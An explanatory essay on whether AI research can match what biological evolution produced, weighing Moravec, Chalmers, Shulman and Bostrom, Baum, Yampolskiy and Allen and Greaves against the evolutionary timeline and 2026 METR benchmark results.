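# Can AI research do in decades what evolution did in billions of years? Evolution, culture and the brain as evidence about artificial general intelligence

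## The question and its background

Human intelligence is a product of biological evolution. Our lineage began with single cells some four billion years ago, and natural selection acted on it for almost all of that time before anyone could count or write. Research on artificial intelligence (AI), which tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people, began in the 1950s. Many AI researchers hope to match the human mind within a century of the field's beginning.

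Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about what, if anything, the evolution of human intelligence implies about the difficulty of building artificial general intelligence. Natural selection produced human minds without planning or foresight, which suggests the problem may be easier than it looks. But the process ran across a whole planet for most of that planet's history, which suggests the problem may be harder.

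The research goal is human-level AI, which many people call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, define it as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. They doubt that any machine will be exactly level with people in every field, because software already beats people in many. The first system to meet the definition would probably be far ahead of humans in some fields and only equal to them in others.

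### The timeline

| Event | Roughly how long ago | Share of the whole span |
|---|---|---|
| Last common ancestor of all living things | 4.2 billion years | 100% |
| First nervous systems | 600 million years | 14% |
| Split between the human and chimpanzee lines | 6 million years | 0.14% |
| Earliest known *Homo sapiens* fossils | 300,000 years | 0.007% |
| First writing | 5,200 years | 0.0001% |
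| First AI programs | 70 years | 0.000002% |

The oldest date is the least certain. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this ancestor lived 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion. The estimate uses genes that had already duplicated before the ancestor lived. Both copies have gathered mutations ever since, so the differences between them indicate how much time has passed, once calibrated with fossils and chemical traces in old rocks. Life itself must be older, because the ancestor already had about 2,600 proteins and lived among other microbes. It can't be older than about 4.5 billion years, because the collision that formed the Moon then would have killed anything already alive. *An estimate of the deepest branches of the tree of life* discusses another dating of the ancestor that gave 3.6 to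 4.2 billion years, and one from a narrower set of genes that gave seven billion, which is older than the Earth. An error of a few hundred million years hardly matters for a comparison with seventy years of AI research.

The date of the first nervous systems matters more, because an engineer may be able to skip everything before them. *Five Breakthroughs*, a survey of brain evolution, gives about 600 million years ago as the prevailing view and describes the earliest nervous systems as loose nets with no brain. Budd (2015), in *Early animal evolution and the origins of nervous systems*, argues for a somewhat later origin, towards the end of the Ediacaran period, which ended about 540 million years ago. Budd also warns that organisms without a nervous system can behave in fairly complex ways. On either date, about six-sevenths of life's history had passed before the first neuron appeared.

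The later steps took much less time. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* puts the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, where earlier estimates ranged from 5 to 13 million. The oldest fossils that anthropologists assign to *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and are a little over 300,000 years old. People in Mesopotamia were writing by about 3200 BC.

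The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 grant proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues for a summer project at Dartmouth College the following year (Bender 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The four conjectured that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender, a linguist and critic of the field, objects that they never argued for this and that the term has never referred to one coherent technology. Working programs date from the same years. Christopher Strachey had a computer in Manchester playing draughts by 1952, and in 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, was proving theorems in symbolic logic.

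### Three processes that shape a human mind

Natural selection is only part of what makes an adult mind. It works on populations. Organisms differ, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common. Parents pass on these differences through DNA, which is about three billion letters long in humans. Selection is slow because a human generation lasts 25 years or more and a useful mutation needs many generations to spread. Nothing a parent learns gets into the child's DNA sequence, so the child of two violinists still has to learn to play.

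Learning within a lifetime changes the brain, mainly the strengths of the connections between neurons. It can take a second (a burnt hand) or decades (a profession), and without some way to pass it on, what a person has learned dies with that person. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, estimates that evolution's time scale is about a billion times that of individual learning, nearly four billion years compared with a few. Hannun grants that learning may be the "smart" process and evolution the "dumb" one, but thinks the gap is too wide for this difference to make up for it. However, the ratio compares elapsed times, which are a poor measure of how much useful searching each process did.

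The third process is culture, in which people pick up knowledge, skills and habits from one another by imitation, teaching, talk and writing. Culture can pass on what somebody learned, which selection cannot, and it reaches strangers as readily as children. A new technique can cross a continent within a few years. Each generation can also add to what it received, so culture can build up knowledge that no one person could have invented alone. Researchers call this cumulative culture.

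Reading depends on evolution, culture and individual learning. Writing is too recent, and until the last two centuries was too rare, for natural selection to have built a brain region for it. Instead, a child learns over two or three years of lessons to combine the alphabet, a cultural invention, with sharp eyesight and a capacity for spoken language, which both evolved long before writing.

Two more terms help with the comparison to machines. An outer process shapes an inner process, which does the thinking. In biology, natural selection is the outer process and the brain is the inner one.

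### How present-day AI learns

Most current AI consists of neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic containing adjustable numbers, or parameters. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Gradient descent sets these numbers. The training program measures the network's error on some examples, works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower that error, and nudges each one in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, the new parameters are θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the error, ∇L is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and η is a small step size. For example, suppose a network with a single parameter w predicts w × 2 when the right answer is 6. With w = 1, the squared error is 16 and the slope is −16, so a step size of 0.05 moves w to 1.8 and cuts the error to 5.76. Repeating this brings w close to 3. Natural selection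 has no counterpart to that slope, because mutations arise without regard to which direction would help, and the unhelpful ones drop out later.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". To generate text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are all built on language models. So are the AI "agents" that carry out long tasks. Some of the text an agent generates consists of commands, which other software executes.

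Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making such a model. The developers gather trillions of words, mostly from web pages, books and computer code, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The error on one prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the error is 0.69 if p was one half and 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. Gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this error. Nobody has to label the data, since the text already includes the correct next token. Good prediction also takes more than grammar. For example, the best way for a person or a model to predict the last line of a worked sum is to do the sum.

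Further stages follow, most importantly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program reinforces whatever led to success. At every stage, the training algorithm is the outer process and the trained model is the inner one. It is harder to say which of the three human processes training most resembles, because it starts from a network with no knowledge, adjusts connection strengths as a learning brain does, and uses data that is largely a written record of human culture.

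### Two meanings of "replicate"

When people ask whether AI research can replicate what evolution did, they may mean either of two things.

People who ask whether AI research can do what evolution did may mean rerunning the process or matching the product. Researchers could rerun the process with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that varies candidate solutions, keeps the better ones and repeats. They would fill a computer with artificial creatures, let them compete and reproduce, and wait for intelligence to appear. Matching the product means building a mind as capable as a human one, by any method. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish the two because the evolution of human intelligence implies that running such algorithms is one way to produce that intelligence, but leaves open whether it is the only way or the easiest.

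In chemistry, people have matched a result of evolution without repeating any of the process behind it. Certain bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, using an enzyme that evolved more than a billion years ago. Shortly before the First World War, Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch found a way to make ammonia on an industrial scale with an iron catalyst, heat and high pressure. The dispute is about whether the same can be done with intelligence.

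Hannun orders the positions in between by how much the designer supplies, from least to most. The first is a simulated chemistry in which even self-copying has to arise unaided. Next come programs that start with the ability to reproduce and can evolve their own rules of inheritance, then ordinary evolutionary algorithms with fixed rules. The last is machine learning as most laboratories practise it, where the only evolution is researchers keeping the network designs that work and dropping the others. The less the designer supplies, the more computation the search is likely to need.

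Today's leading AI systems are at that far end. They are attempts to match what evolution produced. AI developers therefore won't necessarily need to search for as long as evolution did, though the length of its search may still be a clue to how rare workable designs for intelligence are.

### AI in December 2026

The best-known measure of how far this route has gone comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers estimate how long a skilled person needs for each of a large set of tasks, many of them in software, and have AI models attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from the human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,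 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, gives METR's newest results for public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about a working week. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend is more reliable than the exact number. Faisal notes that the human times in METR's new set of tasks are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that factor carries over to the new tasks,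 a horizon of one 40-hour working week could actually be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. METR may also have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could alter the doubling time as well, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

The working-week figure also applies only to tasks with checkable answers, the kind on which reinforcement learning works best. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the results useful, although the newest models came much closer than those of a year before. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including the two leading ones,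 on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

Forecasters draw very different conclusions from this record. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that in 2027 a company will be better off with automated AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They base this partly on a METR estimate that AI progress at Anthropic, a leading developer, is running at about twice its historical rate. The author and investor Ramez Naam thinks such forecasts are badly inflated. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. In Faisal's summary, models there succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. Those extrapolations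 also rely on a second benchmark index, so the mismatch is not purely METR's, but a gap that large is hard to explain by method alone.

Even the more optimistic forecast concerns AI research, which is much narrower than virtually all domains of interest. Nobody knows whether the present path leads to human-level AI, and more data of the same kind may not settle the question. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether the recent acceleration reflects a different kind of progress or only larger budgets, and they doubt that benchmark curves can be used to decide. That is one reason people still turn to evolution, the only process known to have produced a human-level mind.

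### Four views

Some hold that because an undirected process produced human intelligence, engineers who can plan ahead will probably produce human-level AI before long. Others reply that evolution succeeded only by searching on a scale that no research programme could repeat in decades. Still others think that nobody can build a mind without first understanding how minds work, and that this understanding is a long way off. Some scholars of human evolution hold that much of human intelligence came from culture and not from individual brains, so comparing AI research with the evolution of the brain leaves out a large part of what made people intelligent.

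## Two opposite lessons drawn from the evolution of intelligence

### Moravec's comparison with flight

In 1977 a chess program won the Minnesota Open against strong amateurs, but computer vision could do only very simple tasks, such as checking whether a screw was at the end of a shaft. The roboticist Hans Moravec, then at Stanford, blamed slow hardware. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he estimated that computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at seeing, and argued from natural history that there was no deeper obstacle. Capable brains had evolved separately in octopuses and in vertebrates, and Moravec reasoned that if something has evolved, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult.

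Moravec compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Early inventors struggled because their engines were too weak for their weight. With enough power even a shingle will fly, in Moravec's phrase, and engineers can then improve the wings by trying them out. Within a few decades aircraft had far surpassed birds. Moravec expected faster computers to help AI as stronger engines had helped flight, because researchers could run crude methods, compare them and refine the ones that worked.

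Moravec's timetable was wrong. He thought the hardware gap could close in ten years and that machines might match people in the 1980s. But the idea that crude methods with a lot of computing power would beat elegant theory has held up much better, and today's neural networks are a fair example of it.

Aircraft have overtaken animals on some measures but not on others. The research project AI Impacts (2020) compared ten flying machines with two animals. The best machine was 50 times more efficient than the best animal at moving a given weight over a given distance. When weight didn't count, the best animal went about 200 times further than the best machine on the same energy. Aircraft also can't feed themselves, heal or reproduce. The comparison therefore supports the claim that engineers can match evolution at one function they care about, but human-level AI has to perform many more functions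 than that.

The comparison does answer the common worry that the brain is too intricate and efficient for anyone to match. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* argues that evolution typically makes things complex, mysterious and efficient even when a simple, inefficient design would serve human purposes almost as well. For example, a bird's wing has to grow from an egg and repair itself, while an aircraft wing does neither. On this view, the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build. However, the argument doesn't establish that a simple design for intelligence exists.

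An early reader of Moravec was less convinced. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is an unsigned set of notes in a computer file labelled with John McCarthy's initials. This reader saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, and thought that existing computers might be enough if programmed well. If so, AI researchers lacked knowledge of what to program, and the builders of aircraft had not been able to get the equivalent knowledge from birds either.

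Moravec also claimed, more boldly, that we shouldn't expect to find anything in nature that our technology can't build. This is false if it refers to the technology of any particular time. In 1976, for example, nobody could build a bacterium from raw materials, though bacteria were common in nature. To infer that we can soon build something because it evolved, we also need a premise about how good engineers are.

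### Chalmers's argument and its two forms

The philosopher David Chalmers reduced the hopeful lesson to a few lines, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. In paraphrase:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, by mechanical and non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution can do that, then people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

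Few scientists would dispute the first line, so the argument depends almost entirely on the second. The reasoning is that evolution produced intelligence without any foresight, and people have some. Chalmers's *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on the original paper, explains that "before long" means roughly "within centuries", a far weaker claim than most people take it to be. One of the commentators, the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, had objected that the evolution of intelligence may involve more complexity than anyone can reproduce artificially. Chalmers concedes that hundreds of millions of years of evolution involved much more complexity than the brain they led to, and has no conclusive answer. But an artificial process would only need to be similar enough to that history to produce an intelligent system, perhaps by a quite different route, and Chalmers would be surprised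 if centuries were too short for that.

Even so, Chalmers treats the evolutionary argument as secondary. His main argument is based on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain in software closely enough to reproduce its behaviour.

Shulman and Bostrom found two different arguments inside this short one. The first, the argument from problem difficulty, treats evolution's success as a clue to how hard the problem is in general:

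1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolutionary processes, then producing human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level AI before long.

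"Non-hard" means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, so that most planets with life would produce human-level intelligence. The second argument, from evolutionary algorithms, starts from the same two premises and then relies on computers instead of engineers' ingenuity:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is non-hard for evolutionary processes.
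3. Before long, computers will be fast enough for evolutionary algorithms to do as much optimisation, on a human timescale, as natural selection did in our past.
4. So running evolutionary algorithms will, before long, produce systems with human-level intelligence.

Both arguments fail if the second premise is false, which it could be if our planet was extraordinarily lucky. The argument from evolutionary algorithms also requires the premise about computing power. Shulman and Bostrom doubt it, because a straightforward simulation of evolution would stay out of reach even after another century of hardware progress at the historical pace. Without that premise, they say, one has to fall back on the argument from problem difficulty, which assumes nothing about computing power but requires engineers to be good at problems that blind search can solve.

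Shulman and Bostrom warn that nothing about evolution supports that confidence in engineers, so it has to come from other evidence, such as the record of AI research. They add that somebody with enough confidence in engineers wouldn't need evolution at all, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that blind search couldn't. The argument from problem difficulty is therefore most useful to people who think engineers can keep up with blind search but aren't sure they can do much better. The recent progress on software tasks is the kind of outside evidence the argument needs, but it also makes the appeal to biology less necessary.

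### What engineers can do that selection cannot

Some of that outside support comes from comparing how engineers and natural selection search. Selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring, and intelligence often doesn't. The human brain is about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, and a human child takes well over a decade to grow up. Where most animals die young, a slow-growing animal with a great capacity for learning may leave fewer descendants than a less intelligent one that breeds early. Engineers can select for intelligence directly, keeping the version of a program that solves more problems even if it uses more electricity.

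A great deal of past selection had nothing to do with thinking, and much of it produced traits that a program doesn't need, such as resistance to disease. Parasites evolve ways round the defences of their hosts, the hosts evolve new defences, and neither gets ahead for long. The gene variant that causes sickle-cell disease, for example, is common in parts of Africa because a single copy of it protects against malaria. Selection spread that variant through the lives and deaths of many people without improving anyone's reasoning.

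Evolution also has no record of which mutations have failed. A mutation that disables an essential protein can kill an embryo, and the same mutation will turn up again in later generations and kill again. The first death doesn't make similar mutations any less frequent either. A programmer can make a search skip a whole class of changes after a few of them have failed. Gradient descent improves on this further by calculating how a small change to each parameter would affect the error.

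Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though a very different design would be better. In the vertebrate eye, nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which causes a blind spot. The octopus eye, which evolved separately, has its nerve connections at the back, so it has no blind spot, as Moravec notes. Small changes could hardly turn the vertebrate retina round, because each one would have to leave the animal seeing at least as well as before. A camera designer who found the same fault could move the wiring in the next model.

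Engineers also start with energy and hardware that already work. Cells had to evolve the chemistry for turning food into usable energy before neurons could exist, whereas a data centre takes electricity from the grid. This may save engineers a lot of time, since according to the 1976 notes, evolution apparently spent most of its time on the lower levels, perhaps on simple cells that had not yet evolved sex.

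Finally, engineers can design the tests. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a series of intelligence tests, each a little harder than the last, so that a program is tested on addition before algebra, whereas natural evolution has no such series. A designed test can also be much faster, since a computer can check a proof in seconds while an animal's fitness takes a lifetime to measure. They doubt that the best setting for evolving intelligence is the one that mimics nature most closely. A sceptic might reply that general intelligence only develops in something close to the real world, and Shulman and Bostrom have no experiment to settle the question.

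Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, these advantages together could reduce the computation an evolutionary algorithm needs by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A chosen target also helps only if somebody can measure it, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for good judgement.

### Baum and the size of the search

Eric Baum, a physicist turned computer scientist, drew a discouraging lesson from the same history in his 2004 book *What is Thought?*. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes the central calculation. Baum treats a genome as a computer program and evolution as a search for a compact program that works. The simplest search would try every string of 0s and 1s in order of length. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, or about 10³⁰, and each extra bit doubles the number.

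Baum very roughly estimates that 10³⁵ creatures lived during the search that led to humans. If each of them had tested one string, evolution could have covered every string up to about 115 bits long, but Baum estimates that human DNA contains about 80 million bits of useful content. A billion times as many creatures would add only 30 bits.

Evolution therefore can't have worked by trying everything. To illustrate what a better search could do, Baum imagines a method that finds the best program of n bits after looking at only n⁴ candidates. The exponent is made up, and the answer is very sensitive to it:

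| Candidates examined for a program of n bits | Total for 80 million bits | Within 10³⁵ trials? |
|---|---|---|
| Every string (2ⁿ) | a number with about 24 million digits | No |
| n⁵ | 3 × 10³⁹ | No |
| n⁴ | 4 × 10³¹ | Yes |
| n³ | 5 × 10²³ | Yes |

Palermo also doubts that the analogy is exact. A search for a program has a definite goal, whereas it isn't clear that a fittest organism exists (ants vastly outnumber people, for example). The calculation rules out brute force, but we can't use it to work out how efficient the real search was.

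Selection did so much better partly because of hill climbing, which means making small changes to something that already works and keeping the improvements. Baum thinks it also did better because genomes became easier to search as they evolved. The gene *ey*, for instance, works roughly as an instruction to build an eye. With genes like that, a single mutation can put a whole body part somewhere new. *Project to Build Programs that Understand* (Baum, 2008) mentions a mutation that gives a fly an extra pair of wings in place of its balancing organs.

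Limbs are another of Baum's examples. As a limb grows, muscle cells attach to the bones, nerves grow towards the muscles, and blood vessels grow towards cells short of oxygen. A mutation that changes the shape of a bone can therefore produce a working limb without matching mutations for the muscles, nerves and blood vessels. If each tissue had a separate blueprint, almost any change to one would badly damage the limb's function.

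The discouraging lesson is that AI has to match what evolution's long search produced. The physicist Steve Hsu argued that most estimates of the computing power AI needs cover simulating a brain but leave out evolving one. Hsu (2008), in *singularity ai and ieee*, adds that children learn so fast because they start with abilities that evolved earlier, such as recognising faces. He thought the best hope was to cheat by copying the brain as closely as possible.

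Baum is more pessimistic than Hsu about the two obvious routes, and considers both simulating evolution and writing a mind by hand hopeless. Evolution involved too many creatures, and each of them interacted with a real world that would take a lot of computation to simulate. Writing a mind by hand is hard because finding the most compact program that fits a body of data is typically NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast on every case as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. A mind also seems to contain many ingenious modules, and Baum thinks working out any one of them would take at least a doctoral dissertation. Baum proposes instead that people name the concepts a program needs and supply examples, while an automated search finds the code one small piece at a time.

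Moravec had used almost the same arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose a design has 30 parts with ten options for each. Testing every combination takes 10³⁰ trials. If a designer can split it into ten units of three parts, each unit takes 1,000 trials and all ten take 10,000, plus some work to fit them together. This saving depends on being able to judge each unit before the whole design exists. An engineer can often do this, and can keep a part that is useless until the next one is ready, but natural selection can't because every intermediate animal has to survive.

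So the size of the search space alone tells us very little about how hard the search is. That depends on whether the problem breaks into parts or has a smooth path of improvement, and evolution's success is some evidence that it does. NP-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than it sounds, because it concerns the worst cases and the best possible answer. Finding the best parameters is NP-hard even for some tiny neural networks, yet gradient descent regularly finds good ones for huge networks.

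Language models have also somewhat weakened the claim about inborn knowledge. They start from random parameters and become fluent without any of the modules that Baum thinks our genes provide, although they need vastly more words than a child hears.

### Yampolskiy on why nobody evolves software

As an April Fools' joke in 2016, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy announced on social media that Google was laying off programmers because evolving neural networks would develop its software. A few journalists asked him for interviews. Yampolskiy then wondered why the announcement wasn't true, given that researchers had been running evolutionary algorithms since the 1950s.

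In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) set a standard for evolving non-trivial software. The program must be one that an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write, and the search must start without an existing version of it and run without human help. Yampolskiy found no published system that met this standard. The field's celebrated results optimised particular solutions, and one system that its makers described as writing software needed about six million generations to print a four-word sentence.

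Yampolskiy then considers possible explanations. Thousands of researchers are unlikely to have all programmed the algorithm wrongly. The environment might be too simple, but self-modifying computer viruses already run on the internet, which is a complex environment. Yampolskiy favours the explanation that the computation required is too large. A longer program needs a longer string to describe it, and every added bit doubles the number of possible strings. Each candidate must also be tested, and for real software the test may be slow or ill-defined. Scoring an evolved operating system, for example, might require people to use every version. And since evolution involves chance, an amount of computation that was enough in one run might not be enough in the next.

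Another reason, given in the paper's conclusion, is that working programs are scattered through a vast space with no gradual path between them. For example, deleting one bracket can break a working program. But this is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage, where Yampolskiy considers the idea that software has no gradual path of improvement. He objects that the same would then apply to animals, which are also solutions to problems, so the standard account of the origin of species would be wrong.

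Baum's work suggests that genomes, unlike programming languages, are organised so that many small changes still produce a working body. If that is right, the failure to evolve ordinary code is evidence that code was a bad choice of what to vary, and only weak evidence about searching for intelligence in general. Neural networks are better in this respect because a small change to one parameter usually makes a small change to the output, so a search can proceed gradually.

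Computers now write programs that easily pass the one-hour standard, as METR's results on software tasks show. But the models that write these programs learned from code written by people, so they don't meet the requirement to evolve software from scratch. Yampolskiy partly anticipated this, writing that evolved programs would be a product of AI and not its cause. He also found some reassurance in his conclusion, because it meant we are unlikely to evolve highly capable and dangerous AI agents, but this doesn't cover agents built in other ways.

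Yampolskiy also gives a reason for caution about the negative result. Until about 2010, artificial neural networks performed much worse than natural ones. It turned out that this was mostly because they lacked data and computing power, though weaker software engineering and a few missing ideas also contributed, so a method can fail for decades and then work. But Yampolskiy thinks the shortage is so much larger for evolution that enough computing power may never exist.

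### Billions of years against seventy

In conversation, people usually put the discouraging lesson more simply. They ask how AI researchers could produce human intelligence in seventy years, or even a hundred, when evolution needed billions.

Like Hannun's ratio, this compares elapsed times, not amounts of searching. A computer can produce a new candidate in milliseconds. Yampolskiy quotes an estimate of about 10¹² generations since life began, or roughly one a day on average, because most of our ancestors were microbes. A phone's processor performs more steps than that in an hour. But that comparison is misleading in the other direction, because each generation was a whole population of organisms living out their lives at the same time, while a processor step is a single small operation. A fair comparison would also have to count the work done in each generation.

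The seventy years spent on AI research are also a bad guide to how much searching has been done, because computing power has grown so quickly. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that the capacity of computers had been growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems did during our evolution. An AI laboratory can now run more computation in a day than the whole field could in its first decade, although more computation doesn't automatically mean more progress.

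Evolution wasn't aimed at producing intelligence, so the billions of years it took don't show that engineers would need as long, or that they could do it quickly. Finding food, moving about and living in groups may have given our ancestors useful abilities that an engineer aiming straight at abstract reasoning would leave out.

Most of the time also went on things that came long before humans. At 25 years per generation, only about 240,000 generations have passed since our line split from the chimpanzees'. When a reader of Hsu's post made a similar point about the short time between *Australopithecus* (an early relative of humans) and Kant, Hsu agreed, explaining that the hard part is building a system that grasps the structure of the world, which a monkey or even a frog already does, and that the step from monkey to human is comparatively easy. The state of computer vision in 2008 fitted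 this view well. By about 2015, though, neural networks were matching people on a standard test of naming the objects in photographs, and researchers had achieved this without rerunning the evolution of the eye.

### Where the two lessons conflict

There is little disagreement about rerunning evolution in full. Baum calls it hopeless, and Yampolskiy thinks the resources may never exist. Many readers would consider Shulman and Bostrom hopeful, but even they doubt that clever shortcuts can save enough resources. Chalmers is more optimistic about artificial evolution, but he allows centuries for it and a different route from the one nature took.

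None of this is evidence against building intelligence some other way, just as chemists made ammonia without repeating the evolution of the bacteria that produce it. An argument from the difficulty of evolving a mind applies to engineers only if they have to find everything evolution found, through a search at least as inefficient.

Moravec and Baum disagree mainly about the third premise of the argument from problem difficulty, that what blind evolution can do without great luck isn't extremely difficult for engineers. Moravec accepts something like it, while Baum thinks people aren't competent to write a program as complicated as a mind. But few developers now try to write one. They set up the training and leave the rest to gradient descent, which is closer to the division of labour Baum recommended than to either of the methods he called hopeless.

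In a passage that Palermo quotes, Baum objects that a network trained only by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating the slopes for gradient descent, cannot change its own learning procedure, whereas evolution produced sex and genes that build whole organs. This is true of a single training run but less so of AI research as a whole, in which people invent new training methods and network designs and pass on the good ones. Whether they can do so fast enough depends partly on how much of what evolution accumulated a mind needs, and on how much of it engineers can get from elsewhere.

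## The view that the mind must be understood before it can be built

The unsigned 1976 notes on Moravec's essay suggested that AI researchers lacked knowledge rather than computing power. On this view, evolution could produce minds without a theory of how they work because it had a planet and billions of years for trial and error. Engineers have neither, so they will have to understand the mind before they can build one.

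### Allen and Greaves's argument

The best-known statement of this view is *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an essay in MIT's *Technology Review* by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines to surpass human abilities by 2045 and calls that point the singularity. Kurzweil's forecast relies on a "law of accelerating returns", under which technical progress compounds. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his prediction that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its early years.

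AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) breaks the reply into numbered steps. In paraphrase:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. The software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a way to copy brains, or from building something equivalent to a brain from scratch.
3. The understanding is unlikely by 2045, because brain science has barely begun and would have to speed up enormously.
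4. Copying a brain is unlikely by 2045, because a scan is of little use without knowledge of how the parts behave.
5. Building an equivalent from scratch is unlikely by 2045, because AI programs remain narrow and break down outside the tasks their makers had in mind.
6. So human-level AI is unlikely by 2045.

Kurzweil's argument depends on brain science accelerating, but Allen and Greaves think it will slow down because of what they call a "complexity brake". The closer neuroscientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so each discovery leaves them with more to explain.

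Allen and Greaves blame evolution for this. *Week 6*, a post on a Harvard blog, quotes their claim that every structure in the brain has been "precisely shaped by millions of years of evolution" for a particular job. A memory chip consists of billions of identical transistors, so an engineer needs to understand only one. If evolution tuned each brain circuit separately, scientists would have to understand each one separately too. Their argument is another form of Baum's discouraging lesson, with the difficulty now in understanding what evolution's long search produced.

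The brake is a claim about how fast useful knowledge grows, so a growing list of unexplained details is only weak evidence for it. Biologists still find new complications in how bacteria control their genes, but companies have used bacteria to make human insulin since the early 1980s. The companies needed to understand only a few mechanisms well. The main disagreement is whether intelligence can also be built with such partial understanding.

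Some of Allen and Greaves's critics thought that copying a brain would avoid the problem. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. But Allen and Greaves had an answer in their essay, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because the diagram leaves out how the parts work together. Which side is right depends on whether the scan records only the brain's wiring or also how every neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change. With all of that information, a programmer could run the simulation without knowing what any circuit was for.

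### Whether the brain's complexity matters

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, answered Allen with an argument about the genome. He estimated that the human genome holds about 800 million bytes, that lossless compression would reduce this to about 50 million, and that perhaps half of that concerns the brain. That leaves 25 million bytes, or 200 million bits, about two and a half times Baum's figure for all the useful content of human DNA. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, so there is about one bit for every 500,000 of them. Evolution therefore can't have specified each circuit individually. The genome must describe patterns that repeat many times, and learning must supply most of the detail.

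This is a good objection to the claim that every structure is precisely shaped, but a weaker one to the claim that brains are hard to understand, because a short description can be very hard to find. Baum's calculation shows how many strings even 115 bits allow. The genome is also useless without a cell to read it and an embryo to grow in, much as a compressed file needs a program to unpack it.

Kurzweil also agreed with Allen and Greaves more than the exchange suggests. He expected researchers to work out the brain's main methods and use them to design intelligent software, rather than simulate a whole brain without understanding it. So the two sides differed mostly over how much there was to learn and how quickly people could learn it.

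Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, gives a more general answer by separating what a circuit does from how its cells do it. In crabs, a cluster of about 30 neurons drives the rhythmic movements of the stomach. Neuroscientists have studied it for decades and still haven't worked out all the interactions among its cell types, ion channels and chemical signals. But an engineer who only needs a rhythm can write one line of code, such as y = sin(2πft), where f is the frequency and t is the time. Much of the crab circuit's complexity comes from the fact that evolution had to build it out of living cells.

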